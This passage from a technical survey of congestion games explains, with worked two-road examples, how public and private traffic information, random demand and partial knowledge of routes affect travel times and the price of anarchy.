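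The system optimum puts 3,750 travellers on the motorway during an incident and gives an average trip time of 19.81 minutes. Compared with this optimum, ignorance and selfish routing together add 1.30 minutes per trip, and public information removes 1.11 minutes of that.

A single formula covers every public signal in this example. If travellers believe that an incident has probability q, both roads have an expected travel time of

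T(q) = 35 − 50/(3(1 + q)).

A public signal moves the belief q away from the prior of 0.2 but leaves its average there. The warning sign moves q to either 0.05 or 0.8, and full information moves it to 0 or 1. T is concave (it flattens as q rises), so its average over these beliefs is lower than its value at 0.2. Any public signal that changes beliefs therefore saves time here. Although the sign is sometimes wrong, it lowers the average travel time to 20.45 minutes, which achieves about 60% of the gain from full information.

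T flattens because a steeper slope delays only people still using the motorway, and fewer use it as an incident becomes more likely. The saving rises from 0.38 minutes per trip when incidents occur on 5% of days to a peak of 1.43 minutes when they occur on about 41%. Beyond that, so many uninformed travellers already avoid the motorway that news of an incident changes less.

### When information moves traffic but saves no time

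Now suppose the incident adds a fixed 10 minutes to the motorway, for instance because of a short detour, but does not change its capacity. The motorway takes 10 + x minutes normally and 20 + x during an incident, which again has probability 0.2.

Uninformed travellers expect the motorway to take 12 + x minutes. Setting this equal to 15 + 2(10 − x) gives x = 7.67 and an average trip of 19.67 minutes. With full information, 8.33 thousand travellers take the motorway on normal days, when the trip takes 18.33 minutes, and 5 thousand take it during incidents, when the trip takes 25 minutes. The average is 0.8 × 18.33 + 0.2 × 25, which is also 19.67 minutes.

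A third of all travellers change road in response to the news, yet the average travel time stays the same. Information shortens the average trip by 0.8 minutes on incident days and lengthens it by 0.2 minutes on normal days, and these effects cancel exactly because there are four normal days for every incident day. The system optimum has a lower average, 19.46 minutes, but announcing the state to everyone does not bring travel times any closer to it.

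This is a case of a general theorem by Ambrogio and colleagues. No information and full public information lead to the same expected total travel time under three conditions:

- Travel times are affine.
- The state changes only the constants, not the slopes.
- All routes are in use, both when nobody knows the state and in every state when everybody does.

The network can have any layout and any number of origins and destinations, and delays on different roads may be correlated. The proof rests on the fact that the equilibrium is the solution of a set of linear equations:

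1. With full information, all routes between the same two places take equally long in each state. Since travel times are affine, this common time is a linear function of the roads' constants, plus a fixed number.
2. The average of such a function over the states equals its value at the average constants.
3. Travellers without information choose routes as if every road had its average constant. Their expected travel time is therefore that same value.

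In the example with the fixed delay, T(q) = 18.33 + 6.67q. This function is a straight line, so spreading beliefs out does not change its average. The same reasoning covers imperfect public signals, provided every route stays in use after every message.

Ambrogio and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one unit of traffic and two roads. The first takes 2 + f₁ and the second takes either 1.8 + d + f₂ or 1.8 − d + f₂, with equal probability. For any d up to 0.8, the average travel time is 2.4 with or without public information. The system optimum averages 2.395 − d²/8, which falls as the disruption becomes more severe because a planner who could assign routes would exploit the difference between the two states. At d = 0.8 it is 2.315, so the gap between equilibrium and optimum grows from 0.2% to 3.7%. Private signals can close some or all of this gap.

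### Which conditions matter

The original example does not meet the condition on slopes, and information saves 1.11 minutes there. The saving therefore depends on the type of disruption as well as its size. An announcement about a detour can save much less time than one about a blocked lane, even if both disruptions would delay the usual traffic equally.

Information also becomes useful again if the delay is long enough to empty a road. With a fixed delay of 40 minutes, informed travellers all take the side road during an incident. That trip takes 35 minutes, and their average over all days is 21.67. Uninformed travellers cannot tell which days to avoid the motorway, so they keep 5.67 thousand vehicles on it every day and average 23.67 minutes. Up to a delay of 25 minutes, informed travellers still use the motorway during incidents, and information saves no time. Beyond that, a longer delay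 no longer affects informed travellers, but it still increases the average travel time of uninformed ones.

The theorem's proof also works if some routes are always empty, as long as the same routes are in use in every state. The theorem can therefore apply to large networks, where most possible routes are never used. The condition fails if the disruption is serious enough to bring new routes into use or empty old ones.

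Information can instead lengthen the average trip when travel times are curved. If the delay is still 10 minutes but the side road takes 15 + y²/2 minutes, 2.87 thousand travellers use the side road without information, and the average trip takes 19.13 minutes. With full information, 2.32 thousand use it on normal days and 4.57 thousand during incidents, and the average trip takes 19.23 minutes, about six seconds longer. When drivers rush to the side road during incidents, each additional car slows it more than the last. This adds more time than drivers save on normal days, when the side road is quieter.

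### When full information makes travel slower

The loss can be much larger than six seconds. Massicot (2019), in *On the role of signaling in mitigation of road-traffic congestion*, found that uninformed drivers can outperform fully informed ones by a factor equal to the price of anarchy, which is 4/3 with affine costs.

The two-road network that reaches the 4/3 bound when the state is known also reaches it here. On any day, one road takes as many minutes as the share of travellers on it, and the other takes one minute however many use it. Each road is equally likely to be the congestible one.

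- If everyone knows the state, everyone takes the congestible road and spends a minute.
- If nobody knows the state, the roads look identical and travellers split evenly. Half of them spend 30 seconds and half spend a minute, so the average is 45 seconds.

The even split is also the system optimum in both states. Drivers who don't know which road is which cannot all crowd onto the same one. If drivers believe with probability q that the first road is the congestible one, their expected travel time is T(q) = 1 − q + q². Because this function is convex, any public signal that changes beliefs raises the average travel time by spreading those beliefs out.

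With affine costs, informing everyone can lengthen the average trip by at most a third, so no example can be worse than this one. Fully informed travellers are in a Wardrop equilibrium in every state, so their total time is at most 4/3 of the system optimum. Uninformed travellers cannot do better than that optimum.

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis also find in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games* that perfect disclosure of road conditions can increase congestion. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (2022) covers an operator who knows about an accident or bad weather and must decide how much to reveal. It includes a numerical example in which more public information makes travel slower if the operator doesn't also use incentives such as tolls.

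Ferguson, Brown and Marden likewise find that public signals can lead to worse results than silence, and they connect the problem to monetary incentives. In the two-road example above, if the operator announces the state and charges a toll worth half a minute on the congestible road, travellers split evenly and the average time returns to 45 seconds. More generally, if the toll on each road equals the expected delay that an additional driver causes to everyone else, given what has been announced, the equilibrium minimises expected total travel time. Better information can lower that minimum but cannot raise it, because it lets traffic vary more closely with the state.

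### When ignorance has no limit

The harm from leaving drivers uninformed has no similar limit. *On the comparative performance of information provision policies in network routing games* (2018), by Massicot and Cédric Langbort, established that the price of anarchy can be unbounded under random road conditions unless drivers receive information. In 2021, the two researchers found that total travel time without any signal can be arbitrarily high relative to the total when drivers know the road conditions.

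Suppose that one of two roads is blocked each day, with equal probability. The clear road's travel time in minutes equals the fraction of travellers on it, and the blocked road takes K minutes, where K is more than 1. Informed travellers all take the clear road and spend one minute. Uninformed travellers split evenly, so half spend K minutes and half spend half a minute, an average of K/2 + 1/4. If the blocked road takes an hour, uninformed travellers average 30.25 minutes instead of one. The ratio of the uninformed average to the informed one grows without limit as K increases.

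The extreme result depends on travellers having no safe alternative. In the running example, the side road takes 35 minutes even with all 10 thousand travellers on it, and incidents never affect it. Uninformed travellers' expected travel time therefore never exceeds 35 minutes, however severe the incident on the motorway. A storm or flood that might hit any route comes closer to the unbounded case than a crash at a known bottleneck does.

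Massicot also compared several ways of informing drivers, including randomised public signals and personal recommendations, two at a time. For each pair, he asked how much worse the first could be than the second. The worst-case ratio was always 1, the usual price of anarchy, or infinity.

### What the planner knows

The losses from the blocked road come from lack of information rather than selfishness, because a planner who did not know which road was blocked would also split the traffic evenly. The price of anarchy of the uninformed equilibrium is therefore exactly one relative to that planner, but it has no upper limit relative to a planner who knows which road is blocked. Any price of anarchy under uncertainty depends on what the planner is assumed to know.

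In the running example, a planner who knows only the prior would put 6,250 travellers on the motorway every day, giving an average travel time of 20.94 minutes.

| Equilibrium | Planner used for comparison | Ratio of average times |
|---|---|---|
| No information, 21.11 | Knows only the prior, 20.94 | 1.008 |
| No information, 21.11 | Knows the state, 19.81 | 1.066 |
| Full information, 20.00 | Knows the state, 19.81 | 1.009 |

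The bound of 4/3 applies to the first and third rows whenever costs are affine. It applies to the third row in each state separately, and to the first because uninformed travellers who care only about expected time respond to average travel times, which are also affine. Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder (2019), in *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand*, point out that random travel times on the roads make no difference to such travellers, and therefore studied a harder problem, in which the number of travellers is random.

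### When the number of travellers is uncertain

Snow keeps some people at home, and a cancelled train makes others drive. Correa and colleagues model this by dividing travellers into groups whose members either all travel or all stay at home. Every possible combination of groups has a known probability, and the groups' decisions can be correlated in any way. Travellers choose a route without knowing who else is out, and they estimate travel times given that they themselves are travelling.

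In one of their examples, the travel time on the first road, in minutes, equals the flow on it, and the second road always takes one minute. One group of one unit of traffic travels every day, and a second group of the same size travels on half of all days. In equilibrium the first group takes the first road, the second group takes the second, and everyone spends a minute. A planner would move half of the first group to the second road, which would cut expected total travel time from 1.5 to 1.25. The equilibrium total is therefore 20% higher than the planner's.

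Correa and colleagues prove that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 with affine travel-time functions, whatever the distribution of demand. For other functions, the bound is also the same as with fixed demand. The planner in the comparison knows the probabilities but must assign each group fixed routes before learning who will travel.

The proof extends the one for fixed demand. In equilibrium, each group uses the routes that are fastest on average over the days when it travels. So if each day's travel times were held at their equilibrium values, switching to the planner's routes could not lower the expected total travel time. On any day, the planner's total calculated with these fixed times exceeds its actual total by at most a quarter of that day's equilibrium total. Averaging over all days gives the same bound of 4/3. The argument still works if road conditions vary as well as demand, for example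 because of snow.

The estimate has to be based on the days when the group travels, because expected total travel time counts each group only on those days. Travellers and planner then give each day the same weight. Correa and colleagues contrast this with a model by Wang, Doan and Chen, in which travellers use the overall distribution of demand, including days when they stay at home. In that model, the price of anarchy can grow without limit as demand becomes more variable.

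Random demand does not make the worst case milder either. In one example, there are two groups of one unit each. Each travels alone on a quarter of days, and both travel on the remaining half. One road takes as many minutes as its flow, and the other always takes 5/3 minutes. Everyone uses the first road because, even with everyone on it, a traveller who is out expects it to take 5/3 minutes too. The expected total travel time is 2.5. A planner would send half of each group to the other road and reduce the total to 1.875, so the ratio is exactly 4/3.

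The bound disappears if the planner can see who is travelling before assigning routes. Correa and colleagues show this with many small groups and two roads. One road takes as many minutes as its flow, and the other always takes one minute. One version has 100 groups of 0.1 units each. Only one group travels on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them travel on the remaining day.

The crowded day is rare, but each group travels on only about one day in a hundred, so someone who is travelling has a 9% chance of being in the crowd. Even so, almost everyone takes the first road, which is nearly empty on all other days. On the crowded day that road takes about 10 minutes, and a planner who knew about the crowd in advance would send 95% of it to the other road. Expected total travel time in equilibrium is 5.6 times what the planner would achieve, and the ratio keeps growing if the number of groups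 increases in the same pattern.

A demand forecast gives an operator some of that planner's advantage. In *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) use machine-learned predictions of total traffic to design coordination mechanisms, which are rules that change the costs drivers face. Their model has parallel roads with affine costs, as in the running example.

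### When each player may or may not turn up

The results so far assume that no single traveller affects congestion. *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. It models a finite number of players, each of whom takes part with a known probability, independently of the others. They all choose routes before knowing who will take part, and the planner they are compared with must also choose routes in advance.

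Independence is a strong assumption for disruptions, because one storm keeps many people at home. Cominetti and colleagues handle this by fixing the weather and other common factors first, so that the probabilities describe only individual reasons for staying at home.

For affine costs, the worst possible ratio depends only on p, the highest probability of taking part among the players:

- It is 4/3 if p is at most 1/4.
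- It is (1 + p + √(p(2 + p))) / (1 − p + √(p(2 + p))) if p lies between 1/4 and about 0.377.
- It is 1 + p + p²/(1 + p) for any higher p.

| Highest probability of taking part | Worst equilibrium / planner | Best equilibrium / planner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.58 |

These are the largest ratios that any network can produce, so the ratio for a particular network may be far smaller. The last column matters because games with a finite number of players can have several equilibria, and an operator may be able to steer players towards a good one.

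The reason for the low value at small p appears on a single road where the delay equals the number of vehicles. If k players choose this road, one who turns up meets p(k − 1) others on average, so the expected delay is

1 + p(k − 1) = (1 − p) + pk.

The road behaves like one whose cost function has a constant term of 1 − p and a slope of p. If p is small and k is large, each player adds little to the total, and the game resembles a nonatomic game with affine costs, for which the bound is 4/3. If p is close to 1, each player has a large effect on the others, and the bound rises to 2.5, the known value for a finite game in which everyone takes part.

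The constant also means that random participation can create inefficiency where there would otherwise be none. In a nonatomic game, if every travel time is proportional to the flow, the equilibrium is the system optimum. Cominetti and colleagues reach all their worst cases on networks with such travel times.

### Routing against link failures

A sender who fears that one of two data links will fail can send the same message along both, which makes it more likely to arrive but adds traffic to both links. A driver cannot take two roads at once but can choose between them at random, and a fleet can divide its vehicles between them.

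Bilo, Moscardelli and Vinci (2018), in *Uniform Mixed Equilibria in Network Congestion Games with Link Failures*, study this kind of protection. Each player must choose ρ routes that share no link and use each with probability 1/ρ. An adversary who knows the routes may then break some links. Since each broken link lies on at most one of the player's routes, k failures affect the player with probability at most k/ρ. In equilibrium, no player can reduce their expected delay by picking a different set of ρ routes. Failures only motivate the rule that players spread their traffic, and do not change travel times in the game.

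The journal version proves that such equilibria exist for affine costs even if some players send more traffic than others. If all players send the same amount, equilibria exist for any travel-time functions. The journal version also gives exact worst-case ratios for affine costs in both cases.

Cominetti and colleagues point out that, when players send equal amounts, these ratios match their own with p = 1/ρ. Two players who choose the same link meet there only some of the time, as if each turned up with probability 1/ρ. The worst ratio is therefore 2.5 with a single route, 1.67 with two, 1.43 with three and 1.33 with four or more.

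The planner in this comparison must also spread each player's traffic over ρ routes, so the ratio leaves out the time lost to the protection itself, which can be the larger loss. If every traveller in the running example chose between the two roads by tossing a coin, each road would carry 5 thousand vehicles. The average trip would take 21.50 minutes, 0.39 more than in the equilibrium without information. The price of anarchy would still be one, because a planner bound by the same rule would also have to split the traffic evenly between the two roads.

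## Who gains when only some travellers are well informed?

In the two-road example, if one traveller in five has an app that reports every incident, app users save an average of 2.27 minutes per trip and everyone else saves about half a minute. The users' advantage shrinks as more people install the app, and it disappears before half of travellers have it.

Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, studied unequally informed travellers choosing between two parallel routes. An incident on the main route makes its travel time rise more steeply with traffic. Incidents happen with probability p and never affect the alternative route, which is at least as slow as the main route when both are empty. A share of travellers subscribes to a service that reports the true state with probability η, which is more than one half and at most one.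 The others receive no useful signal. Everyone knows the demand, the travel-time functions, p and the size of the informed group. The outcome is a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium.

### When a share of travellers knows the state

The two-road example fits this model. Let s be the share of travellers who always know the state, so η = 1. The others know only the prior, but they understand that informed drivers will avoid the motorway during an incident. While s is small, the informed all take the motorway on normal days and all take the side road during incidents. The rest follows in four steps:

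1. If u thousand uninformed travellers take the motorway, it carries u + 10s thousand on normal days and u thousand during incidents.
2. Uninformed travellers use both roads, so the roads must take equally long on average. This means 10 + 1.6u + 8s = 35 − 2u − 16s, which gives u = 6.94 − 6.67s.
3. Informed travellers then average 17.78 + 5.33s minutes, and uninformed travellers average 21.11 − 2.67s.
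4. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall average of 21.11 − 6s + 8s² minutes.

| Share informed | Informed (minutes) | Uninformed (minutes) | Everyone (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 17.78 | 21.11 | 21.11 |
| 10% | 18.31 | 20.84 | 20.59 |
| 20% | 18.84 | 20.58 | 20.23 |
| 30% | 19.38 | 20.31 | 20.03 |
| 37.5% | 19.78 | 20.11 | 19.99 |
| 41.7% or more | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

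The uninformed gain because the informed leave the motorway on the days when each car there causes the most delay. With 20% informed, the motorway takes 32.4 minutes during an incident instead of 37.8. On normal days it is slightly busier and takes 17.6 minutes instead of 16.9. Incidents happen on one day in five, but the time saved on those days is eight times the time lost on a normal day, so the motorway is half a minute faster on average. Some uninformed travellers then switch roads until both have the same average travel time.

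Informing the first fifth of travellers achieves 79% of the time saving from informing everyone. Once 41.7% of travellers are informed, the flows are the same as under full information. If everyone knows the state, 4,170 more vehicles use the motorway on normal days than during incidents, and an informed group of that size can produce the whole difference by switching roads. Both roads then take equally long in each state, so informed travellers are no faster than uninformed ones. The 41.7% threshold does not depend on how often incidents happen.

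The overall average travel time is lowest when 37.5% of travellers are informed, slightly before the advantage disappears. Informing more people still reduces motorway traffic during incidents, but it also adds traffic on normal days, when the motorway already carries more than in the system optimum. Between 37.5% and 41.7%, the second effect is larger and the average rises by 0.8 seconds. This rise is too small to matter in practice, and it would not occur if both roads took the same time when empty. The flows under full information would then be the system optimum in each state, and the average would keep falling until the flows reached that optimum.

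The incentives matter more than those 0.8 seconds. When 37.5% of travellers are informed, an uninformed traveller can still save 20 seconds per trip by getting the app, although this slightly lengthens the average trip. Until a third of travellers are informed, each new user also saves the other travellers time overall. Beyond that, each new user delays existing users by more than they save the remaining uninformed travellers.

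### What the uninformed believe about the informed

Liu and colleagues derive quite different thresholds in their 2016 draft because they assume that uninformed travellers understand less. These travellers know how often informed travellers hear "normal" and "incident", but not that the messages depend on the true state. In the two-road example, they would think that informed drivers take the motorway on 80% of incident days, when those drivers mostly avoid it.

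The draft identifies two thresholds for the share of informed travellers. Below one of them, the informed have shorter trips than the uninformed, and above it everyone's trip takes equally long. The other threshold, which is never higher, is the share beyond which informing more people no longer reduces the overall average. Applied to the two-road example with perfectly accurate signals, the draft's formulas give the following:

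| | Beliefs in the 2016 draft | Uninformed know the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share at which the average is first lowest | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Lowest average (minutes) | 19.84 | 19.99 |
| Share at which the advantage disappears | 83.3% | 41.7% |

Travellers who misunderstand each other are better off on average. Uninformed travellers overestimate how crowded the motorway will be during an incident, so fewer of them use it. This partly corrects the overuse of the motorway on normal days and brings the average travel time close to the system optimum of 19.81 minutes.

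The mistake also keeps information valuable for longer. Suppose half the travellers are informed. The uninformed expect either road to take 21.11 minutes. The side road does take that long on average, but the motorway takes only 19.44. Regular commuters who tried both roads would probably notice the difference, so the draft's assumption is more plausible for occasional visitors or for the first weeks of a new service than for daily commuters.

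The draft's best share of informed drivers can also depend heavily on how often incidents happen. For a numerical example in the paper, its formulas put that share at 28% if incidents occur on 20% of days and at 73% if they occur on 60%. Liu and colleagues work out routes for any accuracy of the signal, but they calculate travel times only for a perfectly accurate one. They note that the model reproduces three effects that Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan found in a 1991 simulation: the best share is below 100%, informed drivers' trips get longer as more drivers are informed, and uninformed drivers benefit too.

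Amin later dropped the assumption about mistaken beliefs, in a 2021 *Operations Research* paper with Wu and Ozdaglar. They find a single threshold for the share of informed travellers when there are two roads and two groups, one perfectly informed and one uninformed. At that threshold the flows stop changing and the informed group's advantage disappears. In the running example, the threshold is the 41.7% calculated above.

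### Do the uninformed always gain?

The gain to uninformed travellers depends on how the incident changes the road. Suppose again that an incident adds a fixed 10 minutes to the motorway without reducing its capacity. An extra car then causes the same delay whether or not there is an incident. As more people become informed, the motorway gets quieter during incidents and busier on normal days. For uninformed travellers these effects cancel, so their average travel time stays at 19.67 minutes however many others are informed.

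When a share s of travellers is informed, their trips average 18.07 + 4.8s minutes. The first informed traveller therefore saves 1.6 minutes, and the saving disappears once a third of travellers are informed. The average over all travellers is 19.67 − 1.6s + 4.8s² minutes, which is lowest, at 19.53, when one in six is informed. This saves 8 seconds per trip on average compared with informing nobody, and no traveller is worse off. Informing everyone about this kind of incident saves no time, by the theorem on fixed delays.

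Uninformed travellers can also lose when others are informed. In the earlier example where full information made travel a third slower, one road takes as many minutes as the share of travellers on it, the other always takes one minute, and only informed travellers know which is which. If a share s is informed, they all take the congestible road, and the uninformed split evenly between the two. Informed travellers take (1 + s)/2 minutes and uninformed travellers average (3 + s)/4, so both times rise with s. Unless everyone is already informed, each uninformed traveller would save time by becoming informed. But once more than half are informed, even the informed travellers take longer than they would if nobody knew which road was which.

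### Several services of different quality

Real travellers use information services that vary in accuracy, so they are not simply informed or uninformed. These services may make the same mistakes or different ones. Wu and colleagues use their general model to examine which service's users have shorter trips.

Wu and colleagues' answer depends on how many of a service's users change route in response to its messages. For each route, they compare the number of users who take it after each possible message and keep the smallest. The sum of these minimums over all routes is the number of users who could be taking the same route every day. The remaining users must change route in response to the messages, and their number is called the impact of information. It cannot exceed the service's total number of users, and the size of the service affects traffic in the model only through this limit.

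Suppose travellers move from service B to service A while all other services keep their users. There are at most three ranges:

- While A is small, its messages move all its users, and they have shorter average trips than B's users.
- In a middle range, neither service is small enough for its size to limit its impact. Users of both have equal average trips, and traffic does not change as people move from B to A.
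- When B is small enough, its users have the shorter trips.

The proof uses the minimum of the expected potential. Wu and colleagues show that when travellers switch from service B to service A, this minimum falls at a rate equal to the advantage of A's users over B's. In the two-road example, it falls until 41.7% of travellers are informed and then stays constant. The minimum is a convex function of the group sizes, so the advantage of using one service over another can shrink but never grow as people switch to it. In the 2016 draft, by contrast, the advantage of informed travellers grows with their number over part of the range, because the uninformed misjudge the motorway.

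One consequence is that the more accurate service may have the worse-off users. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a road with incidents on 20% of days takes 15 + x minutes normally and 15 + 3x during an incident, and a safe road takes 20 + 2y. Ten units of traffic choose between them. One service is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. Solving the equilibrium conditions gives these results:

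| Share using the more accurate service | Whose users have shorter trips? |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | The more accurate service's |
| About 17% to 96% | Neither |
| Above about 96% | The less accurate service's |

When nearly everyone follows the better service, its users crowd onto the same road whenever it sends them the same message. The few who follow the worse service sometimes receive a different message and avoid the crowd. In the example, they have better trips only when market shares are this uneven. For most market shares, users of both services have equally good trips.

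The value of a service also depends on whether its errors are correlated with those of other services. If two services are each right 75% of the time and always send the same message, it makes no difference who uses which. If their errors are independent, the service with fewer users is more valuable, despite being no more accurate, as long as fewer than about 12% of travellers use it.

Whatever the sizes of the groups, users of a service never have longer average trips than people without one. A user could always ignore the messages and travel as those people do, since one traveller's choice does not affect congestion. This argument does not rule out longer average trips for users of the 80% service than for users of the 60% service, because the first group cannot see the second group's messages.

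A less accurate signal also reaches its full effect with fewer users. In the two-road example, if everyone saw the imperfect warning sign described earlier, the motorway would carry 3,310 more vehicles when the sign was dark than when it was lit. A group of that size can produce the whole difference, so the sign has its full effect once 33% of travellers see it. Everyone then averages 20.45 minutes, and making the sign more accurate would help more than showing it to more people.

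### Which service would travellers choose?

Wu and colleagues also let travellers choose a service before they choose routes. In equilibrium, nobody can expect a shorter trip by switching service. This holds exactly when the group sizes minimise the potential. Many combinations of sizes may do so, but they all lead to the same traffic. In the two-road example with a free and perfectly accurate app, any share of users from 41.7% to 100% is an equilibrium. Users and non-users have equally long trips at all these shares, so the number of subscribers is a poor measure of how useful the app is.

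The calculation assumes that using the service takes no effort or money. If travellers considered the effort of checking the app equivalent to losing one minute per trip, they would adopt it only until the time it saved fell to one minute, which happens when 29% of them use it. Charging for the app would also limit adoption, because each new subscriber reduces what the others are willing to pay.

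Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Effect of Information in Bayesian Congestion Games*, report that under certain conditions the group sizes that travellers choose for themselves also minimise the average travel time over all travellers. This is true of two affine roads that take equally long when empty, but not of the running example, where the average is lowest at 37.5%. They also find that unequal information does not raise the limit on how much selfish routing can increase travel time, which stays at a factor of 4/3 when travel times are affine. This limit can hold only relative to a planner who has the same signals as the travellers, because travellers who don't know the state can do arbitrarily worse than a planner who does.

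### Learning that a road exists

All these models assume that travellers know every road and are unsure only about its condition. After a closure, however, drivers may not know about a detour until an app shows it to them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study this kind of ignorance in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. In their model, each group of travellers knows some of the roads and takes the fastest route along them. The paradox occurs when only one group learns of more roads and its own trips then take longer.

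The informational Braess's paradox is named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose two routes each combine a road that always takes one minute with a road whose travel time in minutes equals the share of travellers on it. The two roads come in opposite orders on the two routes. Travellers split evenly and need 1.5 minutes. Now a link that takes no time is added between the midpoints of the routes, so drivers can use both of the roads that slow down with traffic and skip the one-minute roads. They all do so, and the trip takes two minutes. In the informational version, the link is there from the start, and trips lengthen in the same way when everyone learns about it.

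The informational version of Braess's paradox can also occur on networks where the original paradox is impossible. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, roads A and B lead from the origin to a junction, roads C and D lead from there to the destination, and road E goes directly from the origin to the destination. Group 1 has 3.25 units of traffic and knows roads B, C and E. Group 2 has one unit and knows roads A, D and E. Group 1 then learns about road A.

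| Road | Travel time at flow x | Flow before | Time before | Flow after | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| E | x | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

At first every route in use takes 2.5 minutes. To a single member of group 1 who discovers A, the route A–C looks like a bargain at 1.5 minutes. But when the whole group knows about it, the result is different:

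1. Group 1 stops using B and sends more traffic along A and C than it used to send along B and C.
2. The extra traffic slows A, so group 2 leaves the route A–D and moves to E.
3. D, the only road that never slows down, is now empty. Everyone who passes the junction uses C, and fewer people pass it than before.
4. E has to carry the difference. Both groups now need 2.75 minutes, 10% more than before.

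Telling both groups about every road would not help, since the equilibrium travel time would still be 2.75 minutes. Everyone had benefited from the initial ignorance because it kept some traffic on D. Acemoglu and colleagues show that infinitely many affine travel-time functions on this network produce the paradox, so it does not depend on the particular numbers in this example.

### Networks that rule out the paradox

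Whether the paradox can occur depends on the network's layout. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network linearly independent if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Such networks joined end to end form a series of linearly independent networks. On a series with one origin and one destination, learning of more roads never lengthens a group's trip, whatever the travel-time functions. On every other network, some travel-time functions produce the paradox.

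Parallel roads satisfy the condition, so in the two-road example a group's trip cannot become longer because the group learns of a new road. If it did, every road the group had been using must have become slower, and therefore busier. The extra traffic would have to come from travellers in other groups who left roads that had not become busier for roads that had. But those travellers had the same choice before and did not want to switch, and switching has only become less attractive since, so they would not switch now.

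In the example with the junction, the route A–C shares both its roads with other routes, A with A–D and C with B–C. The paradox can occur because the direct road E gives group 2 another route. Without E, the network would be two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, and the paradox could not occur.

When only one group lacks knowledge and then learns of every road, the network need only be series-parallel, meaning that no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. This weaker condition is also the one that rules out Braess's original paradox. The network in the junction example is series-parallel, but both groups there lack some knowledge.

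Few real road networks are series of linearly independent networks. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice and that route guidance may make traffic worse. Their theorem supports the first conclusion more strongly than the second. It shows that an unsafe layout has some travel-time functions for which information does harm, but not that real roads have such functions or that the harm would be large. A planner can quickly check whether a layout is safe, in time proportional to the network's size. If the layout is unsafe, the planner still needs to know how travel times respond to traffic and which drivers already know the detour.

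## Can an operator do better by choosing what to tell each traveller?

An operator can shorten the average trip more by privately recommending a road to each traveller than by making any public announcement. In the two-road example, private recommendations shorten it only slightly, from 20.00 minutes with full information to 19.92. If incidents instead added a 15-minute detour to the motorway, announcements would save no time, but private recommendations would save 20 seconds per trip and achieve the system optimum.

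Information design is economists' term for choosing what other people learn. Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied it to roads in uncertain condition in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first version 2017), and showed that well-chosen signals can reduce congestion. The operator first commits to a signalling rule, known to travellers, that sets each traveller's chance of receiving each message in each network state. Each day then follows the usual sequence, with the operator observing the state and sending messages according to the rule.

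### From messages to recommendations

A rule could use any messages, such as colours, delay estimates or half-truths, but by the revelation principle, route recommendations can produce the same flows. Suppose a rule leads to some equilibrium, and the operator replaces every message after which a traveller takes route a with the single message "take route a". Route a was at least as fast in expectation as any other route after each original message, so it is also at least as fast on average over those messages. The traveller therefore follows the recommendation, and the flows stay the same. Ambrogio and colleagues prove this for any network and any increasing, convex travel times.

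The operator's problem is then to choose a flow f(θ) for each state θ that minimises expected total travel time,

Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_r f_r(θ) T_r(θ),

subject to the obedience condition from earlier, for every pair of routes a and b:

Σ_θ p(θ) f_a(θ) [T_a(θ) − T_b(θ)] ≤ 0.

With two roads, travellers will obey the operator exactly when following the advice makes their average trip no longer than it would be if they always took the motorway or always took the side road. Someone who always takes the motorway departs from the advice only on days when the advice is to take the side road, so comparing the two average trips shows whether travellers will accept that advice. The same reasoning applies with the roads swapped.

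The operator must also decide who receives which recommendation. Ambrogio and colleagues describe a method that gives every traveller the same chance of getting the faster road. It places the travellers around an imaginary circle. Each day the operator picks a random starting point, then sends the first part of the circle to one road and the rest to the other. The number of travellers on each road depends only on the state. Two neighbours may have different trips on a given day, but the differences even out over time.

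### Why advice needs uncertainty

If everyone knows the state, advice cannot change travel times, because it can lead only to lotteries over Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same travel times. Travellers who do not know the state may follow advice to take a road that is slower today because the same advice puts them on the faster road on other days. The operator can therefore keep travel times on the two roads unequal, as the system optimum usually requires.

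The short-cut example from Koessler and colleagues, in which the mediator tosses a coin in the bad state, shows that uncertainty allows new equilibria, but not that they are faster. Travellers lose an average of 20 minutes under this lottery, as much as if they always took the usual road. Telling everyone the state would halve the loss to 10 minutes, because they would take the short cut in the good state and the usual road in the bad one. The lottery would suit only an operator with an aim other than reducing travel time, such as collecting fees on the short cut.

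### An example where more uncertainty helps

Private advice can save time even where public information saves none, as in the earlier example with one unit of traffic and two roads that take 2 + f₁ and 1.8 ± d + f₂ minutes.

In the system optimum, the share of travellers on the first road is 0.45 + d/4 when the second road is slow and 0.45 − d/4 when the second road is fast. Suppose the operator recommends these flows.

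With d = 0.4, the shares are 55% and 35%. A traveller told to take the first road thinks the second is slow with probability 0.55/0.90, or 61%. If the second is slow, the first road is 0.1 minutes faster; otherwise it is 0.3 minutes slower. On average the first road is 0.06 minutes slower, so the traveller ignores the advice.

With d = 0.8, the shares are 65% and 25%, and the same advice raises the probability that the second road is slow to 72%. The first road is then 0.3 minutes faster when the second is slow and 0.5 minutes slower when it is not. On average it is 0.08 minutes faster, so travellers told to take it obey. Travellers told to take the second road obey at any d.

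In general, the obedience condition for the first road is

(0.45 + d/4)(0.1 − d/2) + (0.45 − d/4)(0.1 + d/2) ≤ 0,

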